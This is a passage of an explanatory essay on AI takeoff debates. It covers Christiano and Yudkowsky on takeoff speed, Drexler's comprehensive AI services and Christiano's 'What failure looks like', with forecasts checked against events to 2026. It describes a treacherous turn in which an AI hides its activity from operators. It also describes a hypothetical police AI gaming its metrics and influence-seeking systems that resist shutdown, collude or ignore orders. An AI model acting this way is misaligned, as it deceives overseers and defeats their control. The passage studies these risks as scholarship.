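In Bostrom's account, growth becomes explosive once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Christiano accepted that AI would speed up AI research and that the process would eventually become very fast. But he expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it.

Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. If k is 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to less than one 20,000th of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, it grows about 22,000 times. A tiny difference between two reactors can therefore determine whether one explodes. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might appear only days before one that is great at it, and do nothing noticeable in the meantime.

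Christiano answered that people are already improving AI systems at a good pace. Machines will take over the research when they contribute more to it than people do, and at that point they will be about as fast as the people they replace. He imagined that AI output might double every year for several years under human direction, then in six months once machines were doing the work, then in three months, and so on. Doubling times that keep halving (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...) add up to only twelve months, so the final stage would still be fast, but he thought years of visible acceleration would come before it. He expected computing hardware, software and the research behind them to make up 10% to 20% of the economy by the time machines took over the research.

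The chain reaction is a good analogy if machines have to improve themselves without human help, or if people cannot make the crucial kind of improvement. If people and machines can do the same research and work side by side, total progress is the sum of their contributions, which has no critical point at which it suddenly takes off. Christiano allowed for one exception, in which developers refuse for some time to use AI in their research and then change their minds, and the backlog could produce a very fast takeoff.

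### Thresholds

An AI might also have to cross some threshold before it becomes generally capable. One candidate is universality, the ability to learn almost anything given enough time. Christiano did not think crossing it would make a system powerful at once. He expected designers to reach universality as early as they could because it is so useful, and he expected the first universal systems to be slow, expensive and in many ways worse than people.

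Yudkowsky found this plausible but said it left out the next step. Someone excited by the result would run the same system on a hundred times as many chips, and nothing in the argument suggested that another five years would then pass. The early system might also combine its new generality with skills no ape ever had, such as learning to play Go at a superhuman level in a day.

His best example concerned strategy. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators, but expects them to catch it, does nothing suspicious, while an AI that can hide everything attacks. The second AI may be only slightly more capable, but it behaves completely differently. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it does not depend on a jump in capability. Gradual progress before that point would give people more experience with weaker systems, but that experience might not include the most dangerous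 behaviour.

### How often technology jumps

Both men cited many inventions, and examples are easy to find on either side. AI Impacts tried to collect them systematically in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They looked for historical data, extrapolated the earlier trend, and calculated how many years early each advance had come. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

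The group completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and in 20 of the trends it found at least one jump worth at least ten years of progress. It traced 88 such jumps to 63 events, and 39 of the jumps were worth at least a century. Many of the earlier trends were so irregular that it was hard to say what progress to expect. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century that the researchers judged clearly outside the earlier trend. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the rates they found are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

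*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, which range from an Egyptian pyramid to a superconductor. The clearest is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was also a jump by only some measures. It took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, which was a huge improvement for short messages, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

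The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, supports a point on each side. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but none could cross the ocean until its range reached about 1,600 miles. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. So steady improvement can produce a sudden result, as Yudkowsky said. But people could have predicted this result if they had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes instead of the transatlantic record. Someone who wants warning of a jump in AI would have to know which underlying quantities to follow.

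In computing, AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when a program called AlexNet drew wide attention to neural networks, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's Go system would just about qualify as a moderate jump. Large jumps are therefore uncommon enough that one should want a particular reason to expect one in AI, but the reason need not be overwhelming, because such jumps do sometimes happen. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, also came to doubt that the existing arguments provided such a reason.

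### Whether economic growth is the right measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected AI to advance quickly, objected to Christiano's test in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He thought people who want to reduce AI risk should care about the *point of no return*, after which they can no longer prevent the bad outcome. This could come well before world output accelerates. For example, an AI might become good enough at persuasion or hacking to make its victory inevitable before most companies had bought it, while economic growth was still normal. Kokotajlo also thought people used "takeoff speed" as shorthand for several things that might not be correlated, such as how much warning there would be and how many actors would be involved.

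Output statistics can also hide large differences between technologies. Suppose AI makes half the goods in the economy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. The same basket of goods then costs 55% of what it did. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost just over 50% of its original price, so measured output would be almost the same.

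Even smooth progress could fail Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* described AI output growing steadily but so fast that it remained a small part of the economy until shortly before it became most of it. A reply to the post put the dividing line at roughly a tripling of AI output every year. In an economy where human output stays fixed at 1 and AI produces the rest, annual tripling means the first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier AI output was only 1/81, so the total has almost doubled since then, and ordinary human growth would complete the doubling. If AI output quadruples annually, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 0.5, and the total has risen by only about half in the previous four years, so takeoff counts as "fast" even though the technology has not jumped.

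Tom Davidson, who modelled the effects of growing computing power, avoided this difficulty by measuring what AI could do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could perform all of it. Assuming AI reaches 100% by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that the transition takes less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten. He expected AI to automate AI research before most of the economy, which would speed up the last stage. His estimates are compatible with Christiano's main idea, but they also allow a substantial chance of a takeoff that economists would hardly notice in time.

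### What was left of the decisive advantage

Christiano's claim was about the world before powerful AI. He imagined planning for AI safety in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while others imagined a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He did not rule out somebody gaining one later.

Christiano's arguments make it harder for a small group to win by surprise. If a prototype could improve itself to world-ending power in a day, he thought, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first. Similarly, he argued that if an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less on a weaker system, gained a large military lead, and used it to take everything that owner had. But these arguments also imply that the decisive moment would come earlier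 and favour those who are already rich and well armed, such as a large company or a state. In 2021 or soon after, Christiano said he gave about a 10% to 20% chance to a singleton stopping economic growth before output ever doubles in four years.

A late acceleration could also bring the problem back, as in Bostrom's one-year takeoff. If doubling times keep halving in Christiano's pattern, a leading project doubles its capability four times in a little over eleven months, while a rival six months behind has not yet doubled once. From 2019 on, researchers separately disputed whether such a lead would survive spying, copying and government intervention.

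Vanessa Kosoy argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff is in some ways more dangerous. Making an AI safe probably means giving up some capability. In a fast takeoff, the first aligned superintelligence has only humans to contend with, and it needs just enough power to stop anybody from building an unaligned one. In a slow takeoff, people will already have deployed several very capable systems, some of them probably unaligned. The aligned systems then have to compete with the unaligned ones while staying safe. Christiano agreed that neither scenario was simply easier than the other.

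His position therefore weakened Bostrom's case that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could make one project dominant, but it did not imply that catastrophe was unlikely. Yudkowsky also wrote that even if crude AI somehow doubled the world economy over four years, somebody would build a more powerful system afterwards and everyone would still die.

### The record to December 2026

World output has continued to grow at about 3% a year, apart from the pandemic slump and rebound. This doesn't settle the test yet, because Yudkowsky expected normal growth until the very end and Christiano expected it until a few years before. They had looked for earlier disagreements to bet on and found it frustrating. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had proved him right without having made specific predictions beforehand.

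They did agree on one question to forecast, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, early in 2022, Christiano recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano added that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on bursts of engineering effort than on the steady growth of models.

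Yudkowsky won the bet. An AI system from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and OpenAI announced a gold on 19 July 2025, as a commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* noted that day. Google announced its own gold within days. According to comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. Under the scoring rule Christiano had proposed, Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit, meaning that an observer should double the weight of his view relative to Christiano's. There are two reasons to give this result less weight. Christiano had given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither company's system solved the sixth problem in 2025, the hardest by his definition. He had also said beforehand that the bet was not a good test of steady progress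 in crowded fields, since few people had been working on automated proofs.

AI revenue is better evidence for Christiano. He estimated that general deep-learning systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023. Fortune reported in November 2026 ("Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...") that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in three months, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Christiano had expected investment on this scale well before the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky had doubted that AI could earn so much without running into regulation, though he thought lightly regulated products such as coding tools might be an exception.

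Christiano had suggested a way to weigh such figures. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think that AI revenue before it could stop growing anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each factor of ten equally likely. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue equals $68 billion a year, nearly two thirds of the way along that scale, so the odds of a slow takeoff should have risen by a factor of about 2.8. Taken at face value, this roughly cancels the update he had promised for the Olympiad and leaves him at about 27% for a hard takeoff, close to where he started.

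Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, did not accept the method. He expected a new kind of AI to cause a fast takeoff, and that belief did not imply any forecast of revenue from today's kind. He thought it had always been obvious that AI could earn billions from work such as translation. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also believe that earlier AI will not transform the world, and that this second belief becomes harder to hold as revenue rises. That seems right, but Byrnes's objection is still reasonable at present, because $68 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of world output.

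Christiano was wrong about the pace. In 2021 he guessed that coding assistants like OpenAI's Codex would quickly reach earnings of less than $10 million a year and then double them annually, which would give at most about $320 million by 2026. Coding agents now earn far more than that and write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. He also expected competition to erode the chip designer Nvidia's large profit margins, but Nvidia kept its lead while an entire industry tried to catch up, and in 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

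Scores on new benchmarks have risen even faster. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. At the time, people could solve all of them and the best AI systems scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects. An AI passes a project if its work is at least as good as a professional's. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Anthropic's new model and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

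These gains fit both views. The rise from 2.5% to 21% to 41% passes through the intermediate stages that Christiano predicted, though it took months and he tended to think in years. Yudkowsky could reply that AI systems have learned to do a large share of these projects while world output has barely changed, as he expected. No one can apply AI Impacts' method here, because the benchmark is only a few months old and has no earlier trend for the gains to break.

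Sustained world economic growth of 10% or more would distinguish the two views. Christiano thought such growth was very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that if AI caused it, the world would look much more like Christiano's predicted future than his own. The clearest evidence for Yudkowsky would be an AI taking over while the economy was still growing normally, which would come too late for anyone to collect on a bet. But the passage of time alone could soon count against Christiano's forecast. If world output is to double within 2031, his forecast requires a complete four-year doubling to begin by January 2027.

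## January 2019: Superintelligence as a collection of services

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how fast AI would improve. Eric Drexler thought researchers had also misjudged what kind of thing would be improving. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and from December 2016 he shared a series of documents with people concerned about AI safety. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) collects these documents in about 210 pages.

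Drexler expected superhuman ability to arrive as a growing stock of services, meaning tasks that software performs for a client, such as translating a document. He called this model *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). Most other writing on the subject pictured superintelligence as one mind-like agent. Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarised the report in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. In this model, the stock of services becomes generally intelligent once it includes one that develops new services, because a customer can then order a system for any task that existing systems don't perform.

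Drexler had made a similar turn earlier in his career. Richard Ngo (2019) pointed out in *Comments on CAIS* that Drexler had advocated nanotechnology as precise manufacturing rather than as self-replicating machines.

### Faster progress without a machine that improves itself

Drexler did not dispute that AI could set off an intelligence explosion. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. By 2017 programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the search space.

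Suppose a laboratory's program for finding better training methods discovers one that halves the time needed to train a network. The laboratory uses the method to build a better translator, a better chip-design program and a better search program. The new search program finds the next method sooner, and the newly designed chips run that program faster. The laboratory's stock of methods and tools improves even if none of these programs changes after its release.

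Bostrom's equation for explosive growth would still apply, with I standing for the combined ability of all the tools instead of the intelligence of one system. Growth could be just as fast as in his account, but no single system would outgrow the rest of the world.

Drexler thought people found this hard to see because they confuse learning with competence. An expert who could no longer form new memories could still solve difficult problems, and software developers routinely separate the two abilities. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars collects data from the whole fleet, trains a new version, tests it and sends it to every car, so individual cars don't have to learn from their own trips. A fleet of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as one car, and training costs 1/N as much per car as it would if each learned alone.

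### From a request to a finished design

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. If a city wanted a footbridge, a conversational program would ask what the bridge was for, discuss sketches and produce an informal description. A second program would turn the description into technical specifications, including requirements nobody had thought to mention, such as that the bridge must not sway when a crowd crosses it. The core of the service would then generate candidate designs, simulate them, score them against the specifications and try again, borrowing from a library of earlier designs. Other programs would look for faults in the best candidates, and the city would choose one. Once the bridge was open, the developers would use its performance to decide what to change in the next version of the software.

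Drexler picked design because a good design service needs abilities that could make an AI dangerous: it has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people. Bostrom had warned that even a system that only answers questions might use such abilities to recruit humans as unwitting tools. In Drexler's arrangement, no component has the job of improving itself or steering the future of the world. He wrote that optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because developers keep whichever versions do the job with the least computing, and computing spent on anything else is a disadvantage.

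Shah thought this addressed only part of the concern. It applies well to a system that has finished learning, but safety researchers mostly worry about systems that keep learning or planning while in use.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, raised a harder case in the comments on Shah's post. In his example, somebody asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service has no aims beyond producing a plan, but the plan might involve deceiving anyone who would interfere, or even human extinction. A person who read the plan would reject it. Dai imagined a developer in a hurry who had the service write plans for machines to read instead of people. Shah agreed that the danger would then be in the plan rather than the planner. He suspected that this would make it easier to deal with, but could not really say why.

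Drexler had discussed cancer research himself. He proposed dividing the work among many specialised systems, keeping the human oversight that medical law already requires, and adding software that predicts what people would object to. These precautions make an accident less likely, but they do little about Dai's developer, who removes them on purpose.

### Whether anybody needs a unified agent

The alternative to a collection of services is a single system with general abilities that pursues goals in the world and can rewrite itself. Drexler thought there was surprisingly little practical reason to build one. Companies and armies want particular things done, such as designing a spacecraft or disarming an opponent, and no single job requires every ability at once. Any technique that would let an agent improve itself could first speed up ordinary software development. Putting all of AI research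 inside one machine would not simplify it, because the machine would still have to do everything a laboratory does, and people would not see it happen. With separate systems, people can test each one and have some criticise the proposals of others.

He still expected someone to build such an agent unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many people want to. Good AI services would make building one easier.

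Shah drew the opposite lesson from recent progress in computer vision and language processing, where one network trained on the whole task had beaten systems that people assembled from parts. He agreed that services would come first, since structured systems need less computing power, but expected a unified agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another did the writing. He added that if many services need the same mental faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once,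 in a system that picks up new tasks quickly, but that such a system would be the kind of general AI people were worried about.

Drexler answered that developers can train a network on a whole task and still use it for one bounded job. That is true of translation, but less clearly true of a job like running a company, where the bounds would have to be very wide.

Services built separately might also combine into an agent. Drexler argued that a group of rational agents need not behave like one agent, because its members can compete and check one another, though he wanted more research on how agent-like behaviour might emerge from a group. Ngo expected companies to combine services deliberately. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The remaining system makes decisions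 and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

In the report, though, Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority. Competition would force them to automate fast decisions, such as firing a defensive missile, but strategy leaves time to choose from a list of good options. The United States, for example, revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and the strategy still allows for an immediate response. This is a good reason to think human choice need not slow an organisation down much. But choosing may not amount to control if people cannot judge the options without the system that wrote them. Later accounts of competition between automated firms started from this weakness.

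Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single superhuman system existed. But he thought the model described the early steps better than the period that worried him most, and he wanted technical research to stay focused on agents. He calculated that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers it by five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths lowers it by only four and a half.

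### Superpowers and supercapabilities

Drexler addresses the decisive strategic advantage (DSA) most directly in four short sections near the end of the report. He began with Bostrom's six superpowers: intelligence amplification, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. Bostrom defined these relative to the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can have each. But he also wrote that a full-blown superintelligence would greatly excel at all six tasks, so a reader could easily conclude that every superintelligence has superpowers by nature. Drexler therefore introduced the word *supercapability* for an ability that is enormous by present standards, no matter who else has it.

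Suppose hacking ability could be scored, and all of today's hackers together scored 1. A system that scored 1,000 would have a supercapability, and if it were the only such system, it would also have a superpower. If ten other owners each had a system that scored 500, the rest of the world would total about 5,000, and the first system would lose its superpower but keep its supercapability. It might still be very dangerous, because, as Sotala had argued, an attacker can cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate everyone.

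Here Drexler corrects Bostrom's vocabulary more than his main argument. He accepted that automated AI research could put the first contender far ahead of the second, and that such a lead in strategically important abilities could give the first a decisive advantage. He denied only that superintelligence guarantees such a lead.

Drexler thought a large gap in capability between one machine and the rest of the world was unlikely. Developers can run any design many times and train the copies for different purposes, so a dangerous system would normally have peers that people could use to watch and oppose it. He therefore found it difficult to imagine more AI capability inside a box than in the world outside, whereas the usual picture has a superintelligent AI in a box and humans outside with nothing comparable. To the worry that the AI systems would collude, he replied that collusion is fragile.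 People can use systems with different knowledge and roles, have them compete to find one another's mistakes, and give them no memory of earlier dealings.

### A world that has prepared its defences

Drexler went on to argue that people could live safely alongside superintelligent agents that do not share their values. Since he expected advanced services to exist before such agents, people would have superhuman help in getting ready. Some systems would devise attacks and others would devise defences, in simulations tilted to favour the attackers. People would then put the successful defences in place with a wide margin of safety, keep watch on what untrustworthy actors could physically do, and step in before a threat was ready. He pointed out that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security, so that even a superhuman hacker could not break in. (The proofs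 cover the software. They do not cover an employee whom the hacker persuades to help.)

He preferred this plan to building one agent with the right values and letting it run the world. He thought people would never agree on the values or trust the machine, and that powerful states would probably act against it before it was finished.

The plan depends on Drexler's "unopposed preparation", and Dai asked where the time for it would come from, since somebody could combine the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they existed. Shah, answering for Drexler, suggested that such an agent would not be much more capable than the services. Dai replied that in that case ordinary police and armies would be enough, and Drexler would not have needed to describe special defences. Shah then suggested that there would be a delay because existing training methods produce systems that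 optimise over a limited period, and nobody knew how to make one that plans over the very long term. Dai saw no reason why this breakthrough should come later than the others that comprehensive services would require. Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough to convince everyone.

If the preparation succeeded, the defenders would closely resemble the holders of a decisive advantage. Drexler wanted security systems to have arbitrarily large advantages in intelligence gathering, planning and deployed equipment, and to limit others' physical resources if milder measures were not enough. An organisation that can do this can stop any rival from arming, which is a large part of what Bostrom required of a singleton in 2005.

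Some of the defences, such as secure software, would give nobody power over anyone else, just as putting unpickable locks on every house would protect a street without putting anyone in charge of it. Surveillance and intervention are police powers, though, and a police force strong enough to stop a superintelligence could also stop an election. Drexler wanted the services to be impartial, and he admitted that he had left open what laws and constitutions would keep them so. Several governments could share control, but then a coalition would hold the advantage instead of one state, and the later agents would still be harmless only because somebody else was already much stronger.

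The preparation would also work only if no one opposed it. A government that saw a rival building an unbeatable security system would have a reason to strike early, the same one Drexler gave for striking at an all-powerful agent. He hoped that powerful actors who dislike risk would find enough common interest to prevent this. Stalin's rejection of international nuclear control is a discouraging precedent.

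### One leading developer or many

When Drexler wrote, many companies and universities did AI research independently, and he thought this could continue as research was automated. But he also saw that it might end, because private tools, integrated systems and large budgets favour the biggest organisations, and if progress became steep, the leader could use its tools to get far ahead. For example, two laboratories might start out equal, but one has private tools that let it double its capability every three months, while the other takes six. After two years the first would have doubled eight times and the second four, making the first 16 times as capable.

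This example involves no unified agent, and both laboratories might have perfectly obedient services. So even if one machine is unlikely to outmatch the world, one organisation might still be able to. Drexler did not recommend either concentrating AI abilities or dividing them among organisations. Concentration might make AI easier to control, while giving organisations complementary abilities might make them depend on one another and keep one another honest.

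Drexler concluded in the preface that what AI systems might choose to do looked relatively tractable, which left the question of what people might choose to do with them. Dai disliked this framing because it could let developers tell themselves that they were only building a service and that misuse was somebody else's problem. He also thought the report paid far too little attention to how AI might mislead well-meaning people. Shah was more hopeful, because services could also warn people about their blind spots or about the effects of a new technology. Dai replied, and Shah agreed, that such services might appear only after the simpler ones they depend on, and that it would be hard to restrict access to the simpler ones in the meantime.

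### What became of the model

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler compared most of the report with what had happened since. He thought the abstract model still fitted quite well, but the technology was very different from what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

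He argued that this generality helps with specialisation, because developers can fit a general model to a narrow job with a little extra training or just instructions. But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened his claim that a unified system would be needlessly complicated, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He was also worried that a model trained on human writing can play a hostile agent when prompted to. But language models had proved good at predicting what people approve of, as he had hoped. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious people.

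By December 2026 the leading companies sell general models as services. Customers also use these models as agents, alone or in large teams, for work that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the leading laboratories, agents write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. This is close to Drexler's account of recursive improvement, since AI speeds up AI development while the laboratories release one version after another and no model rewrites itself.

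Drexler underestimated how much people would want agents. He had always allowed for agents with limited tasks, and most agents in use are still of this kind, since a customer sets the task and the agent stops when it is done. But the tasks keep getting longer, and the same model can take on almost any of them. A team of agents may also consist entirely of copies of one model. The copies probably share the same blind spots, which would make them poor critics of one another, and Drexler's argument against collusion relied on critics that differ. A customer can get closer to his design by mixing models from several companies.

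Capability is less widely spread than Drexler expected. Three American companies have the strongest public models, the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. Nobody has a superpower in Bostrom's sense, but a lead of some months is within the range he thought could become decisive if progress accelerated.

As for the period of unopposed preparation, services and agents arrived together in the same products, much as Dai had feared. Today's agents are not the kind that Drexler wanted to defend the world against, but the way they arrived gives no reason to think that defenders will have sole access to the more dangerous kind for long.

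## March 2019: Christiano's account of gradual loss of control

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) came out two months after Drexler's report. It described how people might lose control in the kind of world Christiano had forecast a year earlier, where AI already does much of the world's work before anyone builds a superintelligence. He thought failure would probably not look like what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

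Christiano's alternative had two parts. In Part I, "going out with a whimper", machines become very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards anything else. In Part II, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence for themselves and turn on people once it is too late to stop them. Both parts assume that nobody solves intent alignment, though Christiano thought it more likely that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also acknowledged that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stereotype, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory before companies had deployed AI widely.

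### Goals that are easy to measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model that predicts his reactions and use it to search for a message that will win him over. These methods suit any goal that someone can measure quickly. They are much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Nobody can run that experiment a thousand times and score the results, so helping him requires understanding the question.

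Christiano also noted that it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Organisations already favour the measurable goal, and he expected machine learning to widen the gap because it can try many more strategies. People now strongly influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. In his account, that influence weakens as it competes with forms of reasoning perfected through trial and error.

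Police forces had this problem before they had AI. Sam Clarke, who studied Part I during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the example of CompStat in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). American police departments use CompStat to track crime and police activity, and Clarke explained that its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers also began to leave crimes out of the statistics and to target people of the same age and race as known offenders. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%.

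A hypothetical city lets an AI system assign patrols and deal with the public, and trains it to reduce complaints and increase the number of residents who say they feel safe. At first the system catches more burglars, which improves both measures. Later it lengthens the complaint form, which also reduces complaints. Officials notice, shorten the form and start telephoning residents at random. The system then learns to keep police failures out of the news, so the residents who answer the phone feel safer than they are. After years of such fixes, no official can follow what the system is doing. The city buys a second AI to audit the first, but judges the auditor by how satisfied the council is with its reports, so it can raise its score by reassuring the council.

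Bad targets do limited harm as long as people can recognise and replace them, and *What failure looks like* allows for a long period in which people do so. But Christiano expected that fixing them would become too difficult for human reasoning, and would itself come to depend on trial and error and on some measurable goal. Eventually, he wrote, law enforcement would hide its failures, suppress complaints, and manipulate and coerce citizens. Financial advisers would manipulate investors into believing that their money was changing the world.

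In Christiano's account, there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and thoughtful observers could argue that the machines' aims were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many others would sense something was wrong and demand reforms, but these would be poorly targeted. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

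### An old problem or a new one

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano's account was a prediction or a description of current events. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, asked why AI would make things worse, since a general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what was most likely to go wrong, given that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works. He agreed that advanced AI need not have this weakness, but thought that removing it would in some sense require solving alignment. Shah was more hopeful, because people might use AI to improve their own reasoning and keep up.

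Hanson's objection came from economics. An owner who hires a manager loses something because the manager has different interests and the owner can't see everything the manager does. Economists call the manager's extra gain an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that such losses plausibly grow in proportion to the activity as a whole. If a firm produces 100 and loses 10 to agency rents, a firm ten times as productive would lose 100, and its owner would still be better off, with 900 instead of 90. Hanson thought Christiano's account required losses to grow so much faster than gains that people ended up ruined.

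This is a good objection to the idea that serving people badly is enough to make them poor. It is weaker against the idea that people could lose control, because they could keep getting richer while AI systems accumulated the means to take everything later. Economists' models also rarely include agents more intelligent than their employers.

### How training could select for influence

Christiano's second part describes how developers could accidentally produce AI systems that seek to expand their own influence. He gave organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as existing examples of influence-seeking patterns. Training produces a huge number of slightly different policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps refining those that score well on some objective. The score depends on what a system does, not why it does it. An influence-seeking system would also score well, because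 performing well is a good way to gain influence.

One reader found this circular because training rewards a good score, not the influence that might follow from it. Christiano replied that a competent system that wants paperclips in the very long run would reason that it must score well to get them, and training may select it for scoring well. Bostrom's machine seeks power because power serves the goal its makers gave it, but Christiano worried more about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, whatever goal the developers specified.

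Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would lead a system to do so, while only a narrow range match what the developers intended, which suggests that influence-seeking might be common. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Later on, if it still misunderstood the intended goal slightly, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a better understanding would. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

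Jan Kulveit, a commenter, suggested that influence-seeking might require extra computation, in which case developers could suppress it by favouring systems that use less. Drexler had relied on the same pressure for efficiency. It would help only if the extra computation was a noticeable part of the total needed to run a large system.

Christiano argued that influence-seeking AI systems would be hard to remove once they existed. If people give more responsibility to AI that seems nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. He called attempts to find and suppress influence-seekers "immune systems", and thought they could work only while they had more knowledge than their targets. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to be AI too, and training may have made it an influence-seeker. Drexler had hoped that separate AI services would monitor one another.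 *What failure looks like* applies the same argument to that arrangement, because a messy economy of interacting systems gives influence-seekers more opportunities.

### The failure people could not recover from

At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence by selling useful services, giving sensible advice and looking harmless. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might disappear with the money, or an automated police system might seize resources and defend itself when officials discover its misconduct and try to shut it down. People would understand the danger in general, but its size would be hard to estimate and precautions would be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning. If they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

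Christiano expected this period to end in a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. An influence-seeking system does better by cooperating as long as people could recover from such a failure. Once they could not, it may do better by securing a good position in the aftermath. He expected the failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because people would be least able to recover then and the crisis itself might cause the first malfunctions. Each malfunction would make the world less like the one the other systems had learned to operate in, so more of them would fail, and frightened people would add to the disorder. Afterwards people would share the world with influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to get rid of.

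Loss of control could also happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They would panic and respond, but their response would depend on the same kind of automated systems.

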